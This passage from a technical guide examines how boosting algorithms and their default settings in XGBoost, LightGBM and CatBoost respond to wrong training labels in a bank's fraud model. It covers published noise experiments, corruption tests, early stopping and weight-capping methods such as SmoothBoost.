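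The unpenalised step for a mislabelled example at margin $m$ that is alone in its leaf is $1 + e^{-m}$. Although the loss is logistic, this step grows exponentially with the model's confidence, as AdaBoost's weights do. The penalty $\lambda$ restores the limit by preventing any single example from moving its leaf by more than $1/\lambda$ before shrinkage. The default penalty and minimum leaf size therefore matter as much as the loss, and the three main libraries set them differently. The table combines the settings pages of XGBoost and LightGBM with CatBoost's *Common parameters*.

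| Default | XGBoost | LightGBM | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 penalty $\lambda$ | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Minimum leaf size | Second derivatives sum to at least 1 | About 20 rows, and second derivatives sum to at least 0.001 | None for the default type of tree |
| Learning rate | 0.3 | 0.1 | Automatic for common losses, otherwise 0.03 |
| Tree size | Depth 6 | 31 leaves, any depth | Depth 6 |
| Size of the step for the lone fraud, before shrinkage | 0.98 | 100 | 0.33 for the first of ten steps |

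The last row shows what would happen if the fraud had a leaf to itself. By default, XGBoost does not allow that leaf, because its `min_child_weight` setting requires the second derivatives in a leaf to add up to at least 1. That takes four training rows at a predicted probability of 0.5 and 102 at 0.99. The limit is therefore stricter where the model is more confident, which is also where a wrong label has the largest gradient.

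This protection disappears for numeric targets. Under squared error, every row has a second derivative of 1, so a single row can form a leaf. The penalty halves that leaf's value, which slows the fitting of a bad target but doesn't prevent it. If a mistyped target starts with a residual of 90 and every tree isolates it, 20 rounds at the default learning rate reduce the residual to 3.5. Anyone predicting amounts should raise `min_child_weight`, which under squared error sets the minimum number of rows in a leaf.

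LightGBM relies on a minimum row count per leaf instead. A fraud labelled "legitimate" might share its leaf with 19 correctly labelled frauds, all predicted at 0.99. The leaf value is then −0.80/0.198, or about −4.0. Its magnitude is far less than 100, but still more than twice that of the −1.65 change that would fit the leaf's labels exactly. A learning rate of 0.1 reduces the leaf value to −0.4. LightGBM also estimates the row count from the second derivatives, so it occasionally allows leaves smaller than the minimum.

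A minimum of 20 rows per leaf does little against an attacker who plants 20 similar rows. If all 20 have the wrong label and form one leaf, the step is back to 100, or 10 after shrinkage, which cuts the predicted fraud probability from 0.99 to below 0.01 in one round. Setting `lambda_l2` to 1 reduces the step after shrinkage to 1.65, and the probability falls only to 0.95. The missing penalty may also help explain why experimenters have found LightGBM more vulnerable to outliers than XGBoost.

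Copying settings between libraries can introduce a mistake here. LightGBM also accepts the name `min_child_weight`, but its default is 0.001, a thousandth of XGBoost's. Both libraries can cap a leaf's output more directly with `max_delta_step`, which is off by default. With a cap of 1 and the default learning rate of 0.1, LightGBM would limit each leaf's contribution to 0.1.

CatBoost has the highest penalty but takes ten Newton steps per leaf in two-class problems. If each step applies the penalty separately, the lone fraud's score moves by about 3.1 in total before shrinkage, so the extra steps undo much of the protection. The row minimum does not apply to CatBoost's default trees, but these trees are symmetric, meaning that every node on a level uses the same split. A split that isolates one bad row must therefore also be useful across the rest of the level, which probably makes such splits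 rare.

Class weights can cancel the penalty. When 1% of transactions are frauds, each fraud is often given 99 times the weight of a legitimate payment. If the table lists a legitimate payment as fraud and the model gives it a fraud probability of 0.01, its weighted gradient is 98 and its weighted second derivative is 0.98. With a penalty of 1, the step is then 49.5, compared with 0.98 without the class weight. The payment also almost reaches XGBoost's minimum leaf size by itself. Before using large class weights, the bank should check the labels of its recorded frauds, which are few enough to review.

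XGBoost and LightGBM both offer tree dropout (DART), but the ten-target example gave no reason to expect it to resist wrong labels.

### Sampling by gradient

LightGBM's optional gradient-based one-side sampling (GOSS) saves time by training each tree on only part of the data. By default, it keeps the 20% of rows with the largest gradients and draws a random sample from the rest, equal to 10% of the whole table. With 1,000 rows, it keeps 200 and samples 100 of the other 800. Each sampled row then counts eight times, so the 100 represent all 800.

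GOSS does not systematically give wrong labels more influence. It includes a mislabelled row with a large gradient in every tree, but the large-gradient rows as a group still make up 20% of the total count.

GOSS makes small leaves less stable. Suppose a mislabelled row's seven closest neighbours have correct labels and small gradients. Each neighbour has a one in eight chance of being selected for a tree, so in 39% of trees the mislabelled row appears without any of them. In the other trees, at least one neighbour is present, and each one present counts eight times. The errors balance on average, but a single tree can be badly wrong in that region, so a bank that doubts its labels has a reason to leave GOSS off.

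XGBoost's gradient-based option selects each row with probability proportional to $\sqrt{g^2 + \lambda h^2}$, where $g$ and $h$ are the row's first and second derivatives and $\lambda$ is the penalty. At a predicted fraud probability of 0.99 and $\lambda = 1$, a mislabelled fraud is about 70 times as likely to be selected as a correctly labelled one, though the ratio shrinks once the mislabelled row's selection probability reaches its limit of 1. This option is off by default too. CatBoost samples by default. For binary classification on a CPU, it uses 80% of the rows and a scheme between uniform sampling and sampling by importance.

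### Ordered boosting in CatBoost

An ordinary booster measures each example's residual with a model that has already trained on that example's label, so the residuals are smaller than they would be on new data. *CatBoost* (Prokhorenkova, Gusev and colleagues, 2017) calls the resulting bias a prediction shift and introduces ordered boosting to remove it.

1. Put the $n$ training examples in random order.
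2. Maintain $n$ supporting models, where model $i$ trains only on the first $i$ examples.
3. In each round, compute the residual of example $j$ from model $j-1$, which has never used that example's label.
4. Use these residuals to train the next trees.

Training $n$ models is too slow for most tasks, so CatBoost uses a faster variant. The bias this removes is small on large datasets. Prokhorenkova and colleagues showed that, in a booster with two stumps and two yes-or-no features, reusing the same $n$ examples reduces the effect of the second feature by a fraction of about $1/(n-1)$, which is about 1% with 100 examples and 0.01% with 10,000.

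Removing this bias does not necessarily make a model resistant to wrong labels. In the basic method, a mislabelled example can affect the residuals of all the examples after it in the ordering, which on average is half of the others. Its own residual also stays large, because the model that computes it is never trained on the wrong label. Later trees may therefore keep making splits to separate it from its neighbours. Ordered boosting might still help on a small, noisy table, but its design doesn't guarantee this.

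CatBoost uses ordered boosting by default only when it trains on a GPU with up to 50,000 rows, except in problems with more than two classes. In all other cases, including any training on a CPU, it defaults to plain boosting.

Even the plain method uses random ordering to convert categories into numbers. To encode a shop, CatBoost uses a smoothed average of the labels seen there,

$$\frac{\text{frauds at the shop} + a p}{\text{transactions at the shop} + a},$$

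where $p$ is a prior estimate and $a$ sets its strength. For a training row, the counts include only rows that come earlier in the random order, so the row's own label cannot leak into its features. For a new transaction, they include the whole training set.

This encoding gives a wrong label another way to affect predictions. Suppose a shop has four transactions, all frauds, with $a = 1$ and $p = 0.1$. The shop's encoding for new transactions is 4.1/5 = 0.82. If the table lists one of the frauds as legitimate, the encoding for every future transaction at that shop falls to 0.62, before any tree has used it. At a shop with 4,000 transactions, one wrong label would barely change the encoding.

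CatBoost also has a setting, `has_time`, that replaces the random order with the order of the data. A wrong label from January can then affect the encodings of all later rows from the same shop, while one from December affects almost none. The position of a bad row in the file therefore matters, even though training uses one fixed dataset.

### AdaBoost against bagging

Dietterich's comparison of ensembles (*Machine Learning*, 2000) is the classic evidence that AdaBoost handles noise badly. Dietterich compared AdaBoost with bagging, with trees that choose randomly among the 20 best splits, and with a single C4.5 tree. Without added noise, AdaBoost was significantly better than the single tree on 17 of 33 datasets and never significantly worse.

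Dietterich then corrupted nine of the datasets at random. The table counts the datasets on which AdaBoost was significantly better, significantly worse, or neither.

| Wrong labels added | Against a single tree | Against bagging | Against random splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 better, 0 worse, 3 ties | 5 better, 0 worse, 4 ties | 6 better, 1 worse, 2 ties |
| 5% | 3 better, 3 worse, 3 ties | 1 better, 5 worse, 3 ties | 2 better, 3 worse, 4 ties |
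| 10% | 2 better, 3 worse, 4 ties | 1 better, 6 worse, 2 ties | 1 better, 5 worse, 3 ties |
| 20% | 3 better, 6 worse, 0 ties | 0 better, 6 worse, 3 ties | 0 better, 5 worse, 4 ties |

Adding label errors to 5% of the examples was enough to reverse the ranking of AdaBoost and bagging. Dietterich suggested that bagging benefits because each tree's training sample omits about 37% of the examples, so a given wrong label is missing from many of the samples, but he did not test this explanation.

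The significance test finds differences somewhat too often, and Dietterich chose the nine datasets partly because the methods had differed on them, but the reversal is too consistent for either to explain it. The random errors in his test labels shrink the differences between methods without favouring any method. The study's main limit is its age. It used exponential weights and trees much larger than stumps, with no shrinkage or leaf penalty, so it is strong evidence about AdaBoost with such trees but weak evidence about a modern GBDT.

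### Three gradient boosters on malware

Bhargava and Stamp (2025) compared a standard gradient boosting machine with XGBoost and LightGBM in *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*. They used 8,054 malware files from seven families and described each file by the instructions in its code. They then randomly flipped 10% to 100% of the labels in each family, in steps of 10%.

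All three boosters were about 98% accurate or better on clean data, but the standard boosting machine held up far better than XGBoost and LightGBM when labels were flipped. It performed about as well as a neural network, which did slightly better than a support vector machine. The support vector machine's accuracy barely changed until more than 60% of the labels were wrong. XGBoost and LightGBM performed almost identically to each other and much like a random forest, whose accuracy fell steadily from the first flips, though XGBoost was slightly more robust than the forest.

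Bhargava and Stamp give no tree depths, learning rates or numbers of rounds for the boosters. If they used common defaults, tree size could explain much of the gap, and the result may reflect those settings more than the algorithms. By default, the gradient boosting classifier in the Python library scikit-learn grows trees of depth three, with at most 8 leaves. XGBoost allows 64 leaves and LightGBM allows 31, and larger trees can isolate wrong labels more easily.

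Surviving 60% flipped labels on this seven-family task does not mean that a two-class fraud model could do the same. With seven families, if the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other six, the true family remains the most common label until about 86% of the labels are wrong. With two classes, the wrong label becomes more common than the true one once more than 50% are flipped.

The flips are random, although the paper calls them an attack. They are in the test set according to one passage, but in the training data according to the description of the experiments. The study is a good reason to include a plain, shallow booster among the candidates, but it does not show that XGBoost and LightGBM are fragile in general.

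### RMBoost and eight other boosters

The widest recent comparison supports RMBoost, which minimises the worst-case error probability over a set of plausible data distributions. RMBoost's training differs from AdaBoost's mainly in how it sets votes and weights.

1. Give each of the $n$ examples the weight $1/n$ and train a weak learner on them.
2. Recompute the votes of all weak learners together by solving a linear program.
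3. Take new example weights from the same solution and discard weak learners that no longer help.
4. Train the next weak learner, and stop when none agrees with the weighted labels by more than a set threshold.

An example whose score lies strictly between RMBoost's limits of −½ and ½ keeps a weight of $1/n$, even if it is misclassified. Only examples at a limit can gain or lose weight, so a mislabeled example's weight cannot grow steadily as its margin falls.

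Mazuelas and Álvarez tested RMBoost and eight other boosters on eight small datasets of 540 to 1,055 rows. They split each dataset 100 times, holding out 10% of the rows for testing, and ran every method with default settings. They flipped 10% or 20% of the training labels, either randomly or adversarially. In the random case, every example was equally likely to be flipped. In the adversarial case, they trained LogitBoost on clean labels and flipped the labels of the examples with the largest margins, which are those it classified correctly with the most confidence.

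The table covers six of the nine methods. The clean error is the average of the rounded errors on the eight datasets, and the other columns show the published average increase in error, in percentage points.

| Method | Clean error | 10% random | 20% random | 10% adversarial | 20% adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 18.3% | +3.9 | +8.8 | +8.1 | +16.4 |
| LogitBoost | 18.7% | +3.3 | +7.5 | +6.9 | +16.7 |
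| LPBoost | 22.2% | +4.4 | +9.0 | +8.0 | +18.1 |
| Robust-GBDT | 21.3% | +2.8 | +3.8 | +5.8 | +13.3 |
| XGBoost with quadratic loss | 21.4% | +1.7 | +2.8 | +3.5 | +9.4 |
| RMBoost | 17.9% | +1.7 | +4.1 | +3.9 | +10.8 |

For every method in the table, adversarial flips did about twice as much damage as random flips at the same rate, or more. LPBoost had the largest increase in three of the four noisy settings, as expected, since it maximises the smallest margin on the training set and a mislabelled example is likely to have that margin. LogitBoost's bounded gradients gave it only a slight advantage over AdaBoost, and none under 20% adversarial flips.

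XGBoost with quadratic loss lost the least accuracy, but it was less accurate to begin with. On the diabetes dataset, its error was 34% when trained on clean data, close to the error of about 35% from always predicting the more common label. Randomly flipping 20% of the labels raised XGBoost's error by one point, mainly because it had learned so little from the clean data. AdaBoost's error rose from 27% to 34% on the same dataset, which makes it look much less robust, although its final error was no worse than XGBoost's.

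For this reason, the bank should compare each algorithm's error under noise as well as the increase in error. Under 20% adversarial flips, the average error was about 27% for RMBoost, 30% for XGBoost with quadratic loss and 35% for AdaBoost.

Small differences in the table should not determine which algorithm to choose, because the errors listed for individual datasets do not always match the published averages. For RMBoost at 20% random flips, they imply an average increase of 5.4 points instead of 4.1, and for Robust-GBDT, 0.6 instead of 3.8.

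RMBoost's advantage was also smaller on 5,000 training rows from each of three larger datasets. Under 10% adversarial flips, its error was 32%, 38% and 28%, compared with 32%, 39% and 28% for AdaBoost. At 20%, RMBoost's error was two or three percentage points lower. Mazuelas and Álvarez acknowledge that their algorithm scales poorly with the number of training examples, so RMBoost suits a table of a few thousand rows better than a bank's full transaction history.

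### Why the comparisons disagree

XGBoost looks fragile in the malware study, robust in the experiments of Eisenbürger and colleagues, and both robust and inaccurate in the RMBoost comparison. These results are compatible because the researchers tested different properties and called them all "robustness".

In an XGBoost tree with 64 leaves, the average leaf holds about 9,000 rows of the Covertype data that Eisenbürger and colleagues used, but only about 126 of the malware files. Random label flips average out much better in the larger leaves. The malware data also has four families with fewer than 80 files each, so a few wrong labels can make up a large share of a family.

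The loss also differed, since Eisenbürger and colleagues trained XGBoost as a seven-class classifier, while the RMBoost comparison used quadratic loss. The type of noise can matter as much, as the paired errors on Covertype showed.

None of these comparisons shows how each booster performs when an expert has tuned it for noisy data. Tests at default settings show what a hurried user would get, but they are a poor way to compare the algorithms themselves, because changing the penalty, the minimum leaf size or the number of rounds could reverse a small difference. On present evidence, unmodified AdaBoost with large trees is a poor choice when labels may be wrong, while the ranking of the modern libraries depends on the settings and the data.

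### A corruption test

The bank can settle the question for its own table by adding errors on purpose. It could adapt the test in *Boosting in the presence of label noise* (Bootkrajang and Kabán, 2013). Bootkrajang and Kabán trained on 80% of each dataset after corrupting 10% or 30% of the training labels, kept the test labels clean, and repeated each 150-round run ten times. They tested both symmetric errors and errors that affected the classes unequally.

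1. Have people check the labels of a test set, and set it aside before corrupting anything. Use a second checked set for validation if there is enough data.
2. Choose kinds of corruption that match the threat statement. Random flips, frauds relabelled as legitimate, and flips of the examples with the largest margins make a reasonable start.
3. Corrupt 0%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the training labels. Give every algorithm the same corrupted rows.
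4. Train each candidate with its default settings and again after tuning. Repeat everything with at least ten random seeds.
5. After every round, record the error on the clean test set, the share of frauds caught at a fixed rate of false alarms, and the share of wrong training labels that the model reproduces.
6. Plot these figures by round for each level of corruption.

The plot by round matters because a model that merely learns faster can look robust at a single round. Bootkrajang and Kabán ran AdaBoost with weak learners designed to tolerate wrong labels, and this version had a lower error than standard AdaBoost on four of seven datasets. After running both versions for more rounds, they concluded that the new one converged faster but was still susceptible to label noise.

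They also warn that cross-validation is unreliable when the labels are noisy, unless there is a trusted validation set. This is too pessimistic for labels flipped at random but applies fully to one-sided or deliberate errors. The bank can measure the effect by tuning once on clean validation labels and once on corrupted ones.

If the original table already contains errors, so does the 0% run. Flipping 5% of labels at random in a table where 2% are already wrong gives an error rate of 6.8%, because a few flips correct existing mistakes. The size of the test set also limits what the bank can conclude. If the set contains 400 frauds and a model catches 80% of them, the standard error is two percentage points, so a difference of one point between two models could easily be chance.

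### Corrupting only some of the rounds

This test measures the total damage from wrong labels, but it cannot show whether the damage comes from the first trees. To find out, the bank can corrupt the labels for only the first $k$ rounds, then restore the correct labels and continue training the same ensemble. For comparison, it can train a second ensemble with the same rows' labels corrupted for $k$ later rounds instead, and a third with correct labels throughout.

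Simply comparing the ensembles at the end of training would be misleading, because the first has many clean rounds to recover and the second may have none. The ten transactions with one mistyped target show how large this effect can be. Suppose the correct prediction is always 0, every tree uses the same five-and-five split, the learning rate is 0.1, and the typing error is present for 10 of 100 rounds.

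| | Typing error in the first 10 rounds | Typing error in the last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction for the four companions when the error ends | 16.5 | 13.0 |
| After 10 more rounds on correct targets | 5.8 | 4.5 |
| At round 100 | 0.001 | 13.0 |

At round 100, the late error appears far worse. After equal time to recover, the early error is slightly worse, entirely because the mistyped target raised the starting constant from 0 to 10. If both ensembles start from the correct constant, their figures are identical after equal time to recover, so the first trees have no special importance with fixed splits and squared error.

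Real trees can choose different splits after an early error, and the test should isolate this effect. The bank should therefore use the same starting constant in every run and corrupt the same rows for the same number of rounds, but start the corruption at several different rounds across runs. It should measure the error when the corruption ends and again after a fixed number of clean rounds. If early corruption still does more damage than later corruption after those clean rounds, the first trees do matter on that data. If the gap closes within a few clean rounds, the early damage is mostly temporary.

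In a GBDT, the bank can restart training with the restored labels or use a custom loss that switches labels after round $k$. In AdaBoost, the program must also recompute the stored weights from the current scores and the correct labels before it continues, because those weights still reflect the wrong labels.

Dietterich, Bhargava and Stamp, Mazuelas and Álvarez, and Bootkrajang and Kabán all left the wrong labels in place for every round, so we cannot tell from their results how much of the damage occurred in early rounds and how much in late ones. Someone may have published a test that separates the two.

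## Stopping training early

After choosing an algorithm, the bank has to decide how many rounds to run. Early stopping means tracking the ensemble's performance on validation data and keeping only the rounds up to the best point. It takes little computation and can prevent a model from fitting isolated errors, but it cannot remove errors that the first trees have learned.

### What a booster learns first

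A regression tree chooses the split that most reduces the squared error. If a small group of $m$ examples in a large dataset all have the residual $r$, and the other residuals are near zero, splitting off the group reduces the total squared error by about $mr^2$. Splitting off many examples that share a moderate residual can therefore reduce the error more than splitting off one example with a large residual.

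Suppose the bank predicts losses for 10,000 transactions using trees with a single split. At one shop, 200 transactions have losses €40 above the current prediction. Elsewhere, one mistyped target is €90 too high. Splitting off the shop reduces the squared error by 200 × 40² = 320,000, while isolating the mistyped target reduces it by only 8,100. With a learning rate of 0.1, each tree that splits off the shop reduces the shop's residuals by 10% and the gain from repeating the split by 19%. The first 18 trees therefore all split off the shop, and the 19th isolates the mistyped target. If the bank stops after 18 rounds, the model has learned 85% of the shop's additional losses and almost none of the typing error.

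Larger trees can fit errors in fewer rounds, which leaves less time to stop. A tree with three leaves could separate both the shop and the typing error in the first round, although a real table would contain many other patterns that the tree might split on instead.

Stopping early fails when the errors form a pattern. If a faulty card terminal adds €90 to 50 targets, splitting off those transactions reduces the squared error by 405,000. The first two trees learn the fault, and only the third learns the shop's pattern, so the bank can't get the shop's pattern without the fault by stopping early. Stopping early also fails with yes-or-no labels if most of the frauds at one shop are labelled "legitimate", because the majority label in that shop's leaf is then wrong from the start.

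This account fits the Covertype experiments of Eisenbürger and colleagues, where XGBoost adapted to wrong labels sooner when they favoured one class. Stopping early can also fail when labels are flipped at random, if the model is too simple. Long and Servedio proved that on some data, a booster with a convex loss is as wrong after one round as after any later round.

### What the theorems on stopped boosting cover

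Zhang and Yu (2005), in *Boosting with early stopping*, proved that boosting stopped early is consistent for several losses, including logistic, exponential and squared loss. Their booster limits how much each round can change the ensemble. The limits must add up to infinity, so that the ensemble can reach any combination of weak learners, but the sum of their squares must be finite, which prevents large oscillations. A limit of $k^{-2/3}$ in round $k$ meets both conditions.

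The number of rounds must grow with the number of training examples $m$, but the total step size, which is the sum of the limits, must grow more slowly than $\sqrt{m}$ for logistic loss and $\ln m$ for exponential loss. Zhang and Yu caution against using these rates to rank the losses, because their analysis is probably loose.

For logistic loss with a constant limit of at most $1/\sqrt{m}$, they also give an explicit bound. Let $B$ be the total step size when training stops, and compare the booster with any fixed ensemble whose absolute vote weights sum to $A$. The booster's expected loss on new data exceeds that ensemble's by at most

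$$\frac{(2C+1)B}{\sqrt{m}} + \frac{A+1}{\sqrt{m}} + \frac{A}{A+B},$$

where $C$ depends on the weak learners. The term with $B$ in the numerator grows with every round, because a larger total step size gives the booster more freedom to fit accidents of the sample. The last term shrinks as the booster gets closer to the ensemble it is compared with. The best $B$ grows in proportion to $m^{1/4}$, so 16 times as much data allows twice the total step size and roughly halves the excess loss.

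Zhang and Yu simulated boosting on 100 examples with one feature and a lowest possible error of 25%. The ensemble roughly followed the true pattern after 32 rounds but looked random after 1,024. Boosters with different step limits behaved similarly when their steps added up to the same total. A bank that cuts its learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 should therefore allow about ten times as many rounds.

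In *AdaBoost is Consistent*, Bartlett and Traskin (2007) proved that the error of ordinary AdaBoost, which has no step limits, approaches the lowest possible as the number of examples $n$ grows, if training stops after $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ rounds for any fixed $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. The weak learners must come from a family of limited complexity, but their combinations must be able to bring the exponential loss as low as any function could. Combinations of trees with one more leaf than there are features can do this.

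This result does not tell the bank when to stop. With 10,000 examples, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ gives 100 rounds and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ gives about 3,980, and the theorem allows both. Even in favourable cases, the bound on the excess error shrinks only with the fourth root of $\ln n$, so going from a thousand examples to a million lowers it by 16%. AdaBoost can lose consistency if it runs for about $n^2 \ln n$ rounds, and Bartlett and Traskin left open what happens between the range their theorem allows and that point. Their proof covers squared loss but not logistic loss. *Boosting with the Logistic Loss is Consistent* (Telgarsky, 2013) later proved consistency for versions of AdaBoost that use logistic and similar losses.

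For a bank with bad labels, the most important assumption is that the training examples are drawn independently from the same distribution on which the theorems measure error. If the recorded labels are wrong, the booster approaches the best classifier for the recorded labels. That classifier is also best for the true labels if the labels were flipped at random, but it may not be if the errors are one-sided. For example, if 60% of a certain kind of transaction are frauds and cardholders overlook one fraud in five, only 48% are labeled "fraud", so the best prediction of the recorded label is "legitimate". An attacker who reads the table before choosing which rows to change also breaks the independence assumption.

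### Long runs that did not overfit

Mease and Wyner (2008), in *Evidence Contrary to the Statistical View of Boosting*, challenged the advice to stop early. The statistical view treats boosting as minimising a loss step by step, which suggests that too many steps will overfit. In their main simulation, the true label depended on the sum of five of the 20 features, and 10% of the labels were flipped at random. They trained AdaBoost on 200 examples using trees with eight leaves. Its error on new data with equally noisy labels kept falling over 1,000 rounds and ended at 24.6%.

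They then made changes that people often recommend for noisy data. Each one increased the error at round 1,000.

| Change | Increase in error, in percentage points | Runs in which the change did worse |
|---|---|---|
| Stumps instead of eight-leaf trees | 3.1 | 96 of 100 |
| LogitBoost instead of AdaBoost | 3.1 | 96 of 100 |
| Shrinkage with a learning rate of 0.1 | 2.1 | 95 of 100 |
| At least 15 examples per leaf | 0.5 | 67 of 100 |

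In one test, Mease and Wyner used irrelevant features and 5,000 labels, a random 20% of which differed from the rest. With 256-leaf trees, AdaBoost's test error rose at first and then fell to 20.0%, the lowest possible, even though the ensemble matched every training label. Stopping at the early rise would have kept a worse model. They attribute the recovery to averaging over many different trees, which can shrink the region around each wrong label until new examples almost never land in it.

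The journal published six replies, several of which disputed how far these results extend. Bickel and Ritov trained AdaBoost, also with eight-leaf trees, on 500 examples with two features, and used another 200 examples to choose when to stop. Without stopping, the error began to rise after tens of rounds, and by round 800 the ensemble was only slightly better than copying the label of the nearest training example. Adding eight irrelevant features removed the problem. Mease and Wyner answered that overfitting occurs mostly in such low-dimensional problems, which are unlike the data people usually boost.

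Another of Bickel and Ritov's examples is closer to a bank's transaction table, which contains many repeated categories, such as country and type of shop. They kept the eight irrelevant features but allowed only 24 combinations of the two informative ones, so about 21 training examples shared each combination. Stopping after about two rounds worked very well, but the full run's error was almost halfway between the stopped model's and the nearest-neighbour rule's. Mease and Wyner accept that boosting behaves very differently on discrete data.

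Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani, who had developed the statistical view, reran the main simulation and found that stumps with shrinkage gave the lowest error. Mease and Wyner replied that stumps lose this advantage unless training stops before about round 600, and that nobody knows in advance which round is best. Bennett traced LogitBoost's late deterioration in a related simulation to a numerical fault. LogitBoost had been competitive with AdaBoost until about round 375, when its fixed step became too large for the tiny loss that remained.

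The simulations are good evidence that AdaBoost with large trees can train for many rounds on noisy labels without overfitting, but they give little reason to train a GBDT without early stopping. Current GBDT classifiers usually combine logistic loss with shrinkage, and each of these led to overfitting in Mease and Wyner's runs. AdaBoost also performed worse than bagging in Dietterich's tests with corrupted labels.

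Stopping early matters more if the bank uses the predicted probabilities. After ten rounds of the main simulation, almost all of AdaBoost's probability estimates were above 0.99 or below 0.01, although every true probability was 0.1 or 0.9. The exponential loss on new data grew throughout the run while the error fell, so a bank that monitored the loss would have stopped after one round. Both sides agree that the stopping measure should match the model's purpose.

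### A stopping procedure

1. Set aside validation and test data before training. Keep all transactions from one card in the same set, because a repeated error that appears in both training and validation data looks like a real pattern.
2. Choose a low learning rate, such as 0.05, and a generous maximum number of rounds.
3. After each round, record the measure that the bank cares about, such as the share of frauds caught at a fixed rate of false alarms, as well as the loss.
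4. Set the patience, which is the number of rounds training may continue without a new best result. A patience of 50 rounds at a learning rate of 0.1 corresponds to about 500 at 0.01.
5. Run at least one model to the maximum and plot the whole curve, in case performance recovers after an early decline.
6. If many rounds perform about equally well, prefer an early one.
7. Retrain on the training and validation data together for the chosen number of rounds, then measure the result once on the test set.

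Choosing an early round has some practical support. Bühlmann and Yu report that Roman Lutz won a 2006 prediction competition using LogitBoost with stumps and small steps, stopping before the cross-validation error reached its minimum. They think stopping early probably contributed to his success, but a single competition is weak evidence. If its table is small, the bank can also use cross-validation, averaging the validation curves from several splits before choosing a round.

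Retraining on more data changes the best number of rounds only slightly. If the validation set was a fifth of the combined data, the training set grows by 25%. By the $m^{1/4}$ rule, the total step size should grow by about 6%, or 12 extra rounds for a model that stopped at round 200. Retraining is worthwhile only if the validation rows are at least as trustworthy as the training rows, because any errors in them can now affect the trees.

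The bank can use the corruption test described earlier to measure how much early stopping helps on its own data. Suppose the error on clean test labels is 8% after training on clean labels, 14% after a full run on corrupted labels and 10% if the corrupted run stops early. Early stopping then recovers four of the six percentage points lost. To keep the comparison fair, the bank should use validation data to choose the stopping round for both the clean and the corrupted model.

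### When the validation labels are wrong too

Random flips in the validation set, like those in a test set, do not change the expected order of the models. At flip rate $\eta$, a model with a true error of $e$ has an expected measured error of

$$e(1-\eta) + (1-e)\eta = \eta + (1-2\eta)e.$$

At a flip rate of 20%, true errors of 10% and 12% appear as 26% and 27.2%. The gap shrinks from 2 percentage points to 1.2, which is 60% of its original size.

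The smaller gap is harder to distinguish from chance. The two models disagree on the same rows whether or not the labels are flipped, so the random variation in the measured gap stays about the same. With 20% of labels flipped, the bank needs about 1/0.6² ≈ 2.8 times as many validation rows to compare the models as reliably as it could with correct labels.

Flipped labels can change how models rank under log loss, the usual default for stopping a GBDT classifier. If 99% of a group of transactions are frauds, flipping 20% of the labels at random leaves 79.4% labelled "fraud". A model that correctly predicts 0.99 then has an average log loss of 0.96 on the flipped labels, while a model that predicts 0.794 has a loss of 0.51. On the true labels, the losses are 0.06 and 0.24. Log loss heavily penalises confident predictions that disagree with a wrong label, so it tends to favour rounds in which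 the model is still unsure. Choosing the round by error rate avoids this problem, though the model's probabilities may still need correcting.

One-sided label errors can reverse the ranking of training rounds even when they are compared by error rate. Suppose a validation set of 10,000 transactions contains 1,000 frauds, including 200 small ones that cardholders failed to report and that are labeled legitimate. The training data has the same fault. At round 50, the model still classifies small frauds like other frauds, but by round 300 it has learned to classify them as legitimate.

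| | Round 50 | Round 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported frauds caught, out of 800 | 760 | 760 |
| Unreported frauds caught, out of 200 | 190 | 20 |
| Legitimate payments flagged | 150 | 150 |
| Error on the true labels | 2.0% | 3.7% |
| Error on the recorded labels | 3.8% | 2.1% |

If the bank judged the models by the recorded labels, it would keep training and choose the worse one. More validation data of the same kind would only make it more certain of that choice.

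A backdoor has a similar effect if the validation set includes the attacker's rows, because learning the planted pattern helps the model predict their labels. If the validation set does not contain the pattern, the curve gives the bank no reason to stop.

A small, hand-checked validation set solves the problem of one-sided errors if the checkers can find the unreported frauds. They should look beyond the transactions that the table lists as frauds or the current model flags, because the unreported frauds may be in neither group. A purely random sample is inefficient when frauds are rare, since 1,000 rows will contain only about ten frauds at a 1% fraud rate. The bank can instead sample suspicious transactions heavily and the rest lightly, then weight each row by the inverse of its chance of selection. A checked set helps against a backdoor only if it includes transactions with the planted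 pattern and their correct labels.

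## Limiting the weight of suspect examples

Early stopping limits how long a booster can fit wrong labels. A booster can also limit how much any one example counts during training. Researchers have tried capping every example's weight, ignoring examples that the ensemble keeps getting badly wrong, and giving a GBDT a trust score or a loss that penalizes large errors less heavily. These methods all judge an example mainly by how well the model fits it, so they can mistake a rare but correct example for a wrong one.

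### Capping weights

Servedio (2003), in *Smooth Boosting and Learning with Malicious Noise*, gives an example in which 1% of the data is corrupted and the weak learner still beats chance when up to 10% of its training weight is on corrupted examples. If the booster lets an example's weight grow to 20 times its equal share, the corrupted examples can hold 20% of the weight, and the weak learner may fail. A cap of 10 times the equal share limits them to 10%. A booster with such a cap is called smooth.

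Servedio's algorithm, SmoothBoost, needs a target error $\kappa$ and the weak learner's advantage over chance, $\gamma$. It also uses a small target margin, $\theta = \gamma/(2+\gamma)$.

1. Give each of the $m$ examples a weight of 1 and a running score of 0.
2. Divide the weights by their total and train a weak learner $h_t$ on the result.
3. Add $y_i h_t(x_i) - \theta$ to each example's running score $N_i$.
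4. Set the example's weight to 1 if $N_i$ is negative and to $(1-\gamma)^{N_i/2}$ otherwise.
5. Stop if the average weight is below $\kappa$. Otherwise, go back to step 2.
6. Predict by an equal vote of all the weak learners.

Steps 4 and 5 together cap each example's share of the total weight. No weight exceeds 1, and the total weight is at least $\kappa m$ whenever a weak learner trains, so no example's share exceeds $1/(\kappa m)$. With $\kappa = 0.1$, the cap is ten times the equal share of $1/m$.

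If ten of 1,000 transactions are mislabelled and the first weak learner disagrees with the labels of only those ten, AdaBoost would raise their combined weight from 1% to 50% after one round. SmoothBoost with $\gamma = \kappa = 0.1$ would raise it to 1.05%. If the weak learner keeps returning the correct rule, the ten reach 9.6% of the weight in round 48. Training then stops, and the ensemble classifies all 1,000 transactions correctly.

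SmoothBoost can be much slower than AdaBoost. It is guaranteed to finish within $2/(\kappa\gamma^2\sqrt{1-\gamma})$ rounds, which is 2,108 for these settings, while AdaBoost's bound on training error falls below 10% after 116 rounds.

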